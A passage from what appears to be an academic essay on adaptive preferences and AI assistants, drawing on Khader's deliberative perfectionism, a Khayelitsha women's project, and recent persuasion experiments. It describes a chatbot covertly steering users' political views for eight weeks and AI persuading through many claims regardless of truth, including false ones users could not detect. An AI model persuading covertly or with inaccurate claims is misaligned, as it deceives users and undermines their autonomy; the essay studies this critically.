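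This standard can be much weaker than the one needed to correct Radha. An assistant can mention the cooperative if it judges that joining is worth considering, but to tell her she ought to join, it would have to judge that she would be better off there. A designer could also draw suggestions from several conflicting ideas of a good life, so that Radha hears about a job with shorter hours as well as one with better prospects. Sharma and colleagues propose standardized tests that would let people compare how well assistants support empowerment, which could give users some say over the standard.

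The assistant may still influence what Radha wants. Suppose she takes a trial week at the cooperative and comes to care about equal terms. The job would then be in *M*, and the assistant would have improved her life by her own new goals but found her a worse job by her old ones. London and Heidari's model gives no way to choose between these verdicts while it treats *v* as fixed. Someone who prefers the later verdict because Radha is now glad of the change also has to explain why she shouldn't have had the coaching, which would have made her even gladder.

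Some options are also harmful to have, even for a person who is free to decline them. Suppose Radha wants to be at home in the evenings, and her husband would like her to earn more. While there is no evening work nearby, they have no reason to argue about it. If the assistant finds some, she has to justify refusing it to him, and she may end up taking a job that neither she nor the assistant would have chosen for her.

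## Can conversation settle which wants deserve revision?

An assistant that had talked to Radha before looking for evening work for her would have learned that she wanted her evenings at home, and that the offer would start an argument with her husband. With conversation, designers also might not have to decide in advance what is good for her, since she and the assistant could work it out together.

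### Khader's deliberative perfectionism

Serene Khader worked out a method of this kind for development workers, which she calls deliberative perfectionism. The practitioner promotes flourishing, but she and the people concerned decide together what it means for them. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. The practitioner starts with a vague and minimal idea of flourishing that people in many cultures could accept.
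2. If a woman's preference seems to conflict with that idea, and she formed it in bad conditions, the practitioner suspects that it is adaptive but doesn't yet assume so.
3. The practitioner finds out how the preference really affects the woman's flourishing, and what she would lose by acting differently. This is where the practitioner can catch the errors Khader warns about, such as mistaking a forced trade-off for a lack of self-respect.
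4. Together they fill in the vague idea of flourishing, using the woman's own values, and discuss whether anything should change.
5. If something should, they choose the means together. When the woman is choosing sensibly among bad options, they try to improve the options and leave her preference alone.

Khader adds that deprived people usually stop wanting what is good for them only in some parts of life. Jayamma did not object to her wages but fiercely defended her bodily integrity, so a practitioner could start from what she already insisted on.

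The obvious remedy for the woman who risks HIV to keep her income and her safety is an income that doesn't depend on her husband. But Khader criticizes microcredit, the small loans that development organizations give poor women to start businesses, when lenders treat the income as empowerment in itself. She discusses a woman who faced more violence at home because she earned more, and concludes that money and choices empower a woman only if they lead to greater flourishing. The woman should not have to earn less, since that would let a violent man set the limits of her life. But a practitioner who had consulted her beforehand could have planned for her safety as well as her business.

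The method still uses an outside standard, because the practitioner needs some idea of flourishing to know which preferences to ask about. But the standard is thin, and the women help interpret it. Khader answers the charge of paternalism by saying that the women also help choose the aim and the means. This is a good reply if the women want to flourish. If the hungry wife listens to the practitioner and still thinks wives should eat last, the practitioner has to either stop there or act without her agreement.

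### A project in Khayelitsha

Conradie (2013), in *Can deliberate efforts to realise aspirations increase capabilities?*, describes her attempt from 2005 to 2010 to help poor women in Khayelitsha, a Cape Town township, work out what they wanted. She drew on Sen's idea that people should examine their aspirations in public discussion, but the project had much in common with Khader's method.

Local civic leaders chose 103 of the 180 women who had volunteered. Each woman imagined a birthday party late in a happy life and said what she had achieved by then. About 50 of them attended a course one day a week for eight weeks. They drew their lives as rivers and discussed how race, class, gender and culture restricted women. Four successful businesswomen from the township helped run the course.

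The women's early wishes included a wedding, a university degree and a tombstone for a dead relative. When they had to pick one aspiration to act on, they chose to earn money together. This surprised Conradie, who had arranged for organizations to take them on one or two at a time. She changed the plan and raised money for training, sewing machines and a work centre made from two shipping containers. Of the 25 women she assessed, 23 had gained new capabilities by 2010, though some gains were small and a few women later lost theirs.

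The women also put the thin standard into their own terms. In *Aspirations and human development interventions*, Conradie and Robeyns (2013) compared the women's aspirations with Nussbaum's list and found that all of them fitted on it. But the women laughed when the facilitator brought up living with other species, and most of their aspirations concerned work, housing and independence.

It's less clear that the project changed any adapted wants. Conradie and Robeyns found no sign of adaptation, and suggest that the reflection and action the project required may have prevented it. They accept that adaptation might not have occurred even without the project. This is quite likely, because many of the women had named ambitious goals in a survey before the course began. If anything, eight of the 25 had aimed too high, including five who hoped to go to university.

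The women were also unlikely to be the most resigned people in the township, because they had volunteered and the civic leaders had picked them partly for their promise. Someone like Jayamma might never have filled in the form. In one discussion, all 12 women present said that a lack of personal freedom was a main reason they had left the countryside. The project therefore suggests that discussion, training and equipment together can help people pursue what they already want. However, Conradie had no comparison group, and the government was giving some of the women new houses at the same time.

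### When the want rests on a value

Talking about beliefs and choices is fairly safe. Without giving up any of her goals, Mina can learn that her firm does promote women, and Clara can decide to ask for a raise without rethinking who she is. The hungry wife's conviction that a good wife eats last is different because it is a value by which she judges herself and other things.

If a practitioner argued her out of it, she might come to see twenty years of going short as a waste, and her mother, who taught her to do it, as someone who wronged her. She might also become less able to run her life. She knows what to do each day because she knows what a good wife does, and her neighbours respect her for doing it. If she loses that value before she has another, she could have nothing to plan by. Khader has a related worry about theories of autonomy that would lead practitioners to encourage people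 to abandon their value systems.

The women of Khayelitsha give this objection some support. Fifteen of them told Conradie that they could not live or succeed without their culture. One said, "If you don't have tradition or culture you are not a person." Yet most of the group refused to follow customs about how a wife should behave towards her husband, while keeping the rest of their culture. A practitioner could help the hungry wife do something similar by asking about other values she holds. If she thinks a good mother looks after everyone in the house, she might ask herself why that doesn't include her.

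The women of Nussbaum's desert village became much more discontented and were still glad of the change, so distress alone isn't a decisive objection. But the person who revises her values bears the risk. Liziwe, one of the women in Khayelitsha, had been expected to stay home and do the housework. When she told her husband she was going out, she expected him to slap her, and said, "I am waiting for you to hit me." He didn't, and by 2010 she was earning money sewing men's trousers. In a note, Conradie records that another husband murdered one of the project's mentors in 2012. She doesn't connect the killing with the project, but it shows how badly a confrontation like Liziwe's might have ended.

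### What changes when the practitioner is an AI

An AI would have some advantages over Conradie, who worked through interpreters and thought she had missed much of what the women left unsaid. One of them, Vida, told her, "Our custom is not to say things directly." An AI assistant could talk to each woman in her own language every evening for years, and she could end the conversation whenever she liked. It might still miss hints, but it would have many more chances to ask.

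The businesswomen who helped with the course came from the same township as Liziwe, which showed that someone like her could succeed. An assistant can only describe such women, and it can't give anyone a sewing machine. Conradie and Robeyns ask whether it is ethical to work on people's aspirations without also helping to provide the means to achieve them, because this may only frustrate people. An assistant would do this to Radha if it persuaded her to want skilled work but couldn't find her any.

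An AI practitioner also answers to a company. Conradie could give up her own plan when the women chose to work together, but an assistant can't change what its developer trained it to do, and Radha has no meeting where she can object. The developer may also want the assistant to avoid subjects that make users uncomfortable, because uncomfortable users may leave.

### Talking alone and talking together

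The Khayelitsha women named their group Someleze, which means "we strengthen each other" in Xhosa. A woman who talks only to an assistant doesn't get this mutual support, and she may not learn that other women share her situation.

Suppose ten women at Radha's kiln resent their pay, and each would complain if she knew that three others would join her. Each tells her own assistant that there is no point in complaining. As far as she knows, she's right, and an assistant that hears only from her may conclude that she has accepted her wages. If four of the women said what they thought at a meeting, all ten would know they had enough support to complain, without anyone's values having to change.

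Meeting others can also change how a woman explains her situation. If she thinks she is the only one who can't manage on her wages, she may blame herself for being careless with money. If every woman at the kiln has the same trouble and none of the men do, the wages are a better explanation. An assistant could tell her this, but she would have to take its word for it.

Groups can also cause problems. In Khayelitsha, quarrels drove some women to work alone, and others complained that neighbours "pulled down" women who got ahead. The hungry wife might tell a machine things she would never say in front of her mother-in-law. An assistant could therefore be most useful before a meeting, by helping her work out what she thinks and then suggesting that she talk to other women. It could also offer to introduce women with the same complaint, provided that each agreed and that none of them was the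 kiln owner posing as someone else.

### More persuasive than debate champions

Khader's method depends on the practitioner and the woman being able to influence each other, which is harder if one of them is much better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

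The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

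The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to writing as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were false.

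If people are persuaded more by how many claims they hear than by whether the claims are true, a woman's change of mind is weak evidence that her new want is better. That makes it harder to settle by conversation which wants to revise. The assistant described earlier was right about only 80 of the 260 workers it suspected of adaptation. If it talks to all 260 and 200 end up agreeing that they should want more, at least 120 of those 200 had not adapted. Some of them may have learned something useful, but an assistant that was really deliberating would often find that it should change its own mind instead. Developers could check whether an assistant is deliberating by counting how often it drops a suspicion after hearing the user's reasons.

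### Hints and open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

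Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a broader scale of three questions, the effect was small but statistically significant. The open conversation moved support by 21 points. The hidden arguments had few chances to work, since the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of the group. Users whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

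The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The result is reassuring about covert steering but less reassuring about openness as a safeguard. People in the open conversation knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded many of them. This influence would pass Colburn's test because nobody hid it. Telling the hungry wife that her assistant is trying to persuade women to eat more therefore respects her more than hiding it would, but it doesn't make her the assistant's equal in an argument.

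Users might still get less open argument than they would benefit from. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to the opening messages of 437 conversations, then scored both these and subtler replies with a model trained to predict what people like. The subtle replies scored higher. A developer who trains an assistant on such scores may teach it to hint at Radha's pay, or not to mention it, when a frank discussion would give her a better chance to answer back.

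Views about government policy differ from wants formed by deprivation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it, whereas the hungry wife acts on her view of meals every day. Changing a survey rating is also risk-free, but Radha could lose her job if she acted on a new wish for equal pay. Hackenburg and colleagues did test one real decision, whether to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised average donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7, but neither had a detectable effect when the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. This suggests that adapted wants would be harder to shift than the experiments imply.

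Other differences could make Radha easier to persuade. Basic income rarely comes up in conversation, but her pay is relevant whenever she asks about rent, food or school fees. Her assistant could return to the subject for years, each time before the effect of the last conversation had faded. It would also know what she worries about. Neither team studied anyone in a position like hers, so it is unknown whether an AI could talk someone out of a lifelong want, or how that person would feel about it afterwards.

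### Values that people can put into words

Two proposals would give an assistant a more reliable guide than what a user says at the end of a conversation. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, need a better way to represent what people value. A list of preferences shows that someone ranks one thing above another but not why, so it can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a response to social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open to interpretation. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which specify what kind of thing counts as a value without specifying which values people should have, much as a grammar specifies what counts as a sentence.

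Their main example is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone replies with a slogan or a verdict, the model asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose well. One person who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to mention opportunities for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience. The method counts such criteria as values if they matter as more than a means to something else.

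Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The researchers combine these judgments into a graph to look for the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

Questions like these could help with some adapted wants. When Radha says she is content, an assistant could ask what she pays attention to in judging a job. If she mentions being home when her children are and having enough for their school fees, equal pay would serve something she values. But the hungry wife could answer just as well. She might say that she checks whether her sons are full and whether her husband has had the best piece. She values these things for their own sake, and they are neither slogans nor passing wishes, so they would pass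 the test even though her society taught her to put herself last.

Comparing values gives her more room to reconsider. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value can improve on another by correcting an error or an omission in it. For example, caring for the whole family, including herself, might correct an omission in caring only for its men. If she accepts that, she will have revised her value for a reason she recognizes. But if the other women in her village compare the two values, they may judge that deferring to one's husband is wiser, and if Americans do, an outside majority will have judged her way of life.

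Edelman and colleagues want future assistants to act as stewards of a person's values, for example by finding out whether someone who asks about health wants vitality and joy or just better test results. They list as an open question how to tell whether such an assistant is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating its user. The persuasion experiments make that question urgent, because an assistant that interviews someone about her values also chooses the questions.

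### Would people with adapted wants negotiate as equals?

The other proposal moves the discussion from each user to society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to follow negotiated norms instead of their users' preferences, and one of their reasons is the problem of adaptive preferences. When a person's preferences change because she has learned something, the later ones are better informed, but when they change in response to oppression or addiction, nothing makes the later ones more rational, so an AI has no obvious reason to prefer them.

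They suggest some of those norms. A good assistant would admit its uncertainty about what a person wants and help her make an informed choice when her options are hard to compare. It would sometimes put her values ahead of her immediate requests, and let those values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating her. Other kinds of AI would have other norms. Self-driving cars, for example, would follow the rules of the road.

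One attraction of this approach is that people only have to agree on how assistants should behave, not on what makes a life good. For example, they could negotiate whether an assistant should point out that a user's pay seems to be below the legal rate. But people with adapted wants could do badly in that negotiation. Suppose employers would lose 3 points from a norm requiring this warning, and a worker who minds being underpaid would gain 8. She would give up the norm only for something worth at least 8 to her, and employers would give up at most 3 to be rid of it, so the norm survives. Radha doesn't mind being underpaid, so the norm is worth nothing to her and she would trade it for a free month of the service. Both sides would count the deal as a gain, but Radha would lose a warning she might one day need.

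Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two standards for a fair agreement. The first requires that everyone benefit compared with a bargaining position that was fair to begin with. Radha does benefit from her deal, so anyone who objects to it under this standard has to argue that her starting position, including her low expectations, was unfair. The second standard, which they take from the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, requires that each person could justify the agreement to the others as reasonable people. This protects Radha better, because she could reasonably reject the deal even if she doesn't. But someone then has to decide what she could reasonably reject, and can't find out by asking her.

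They also suggest that when people disagree about what is harmful, the judgments of those most directly affected might count for more, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. This was only partly true of Jayamma. She knew far more about the kiln than any designer would, including what happened to workers who made trouble, but she didn't regard her lower pay as a harm. Giving her judgment extra weight would have made it harder for others to raise the subject.

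Letting better-off women speak for Jayamma would repeat the errors Khader warns about, since they might demand a confrontation whose consequences only she would suffer. It would be fairer for women in her position to meet among themselves before anyone negotiates, as the women of Khayelitsha did before they chose what to work on. They could compare their wages and fears, then bring their own demands to the negotiation. Someone would still have to pay for the meeting and invite women who hadn't asked for one.
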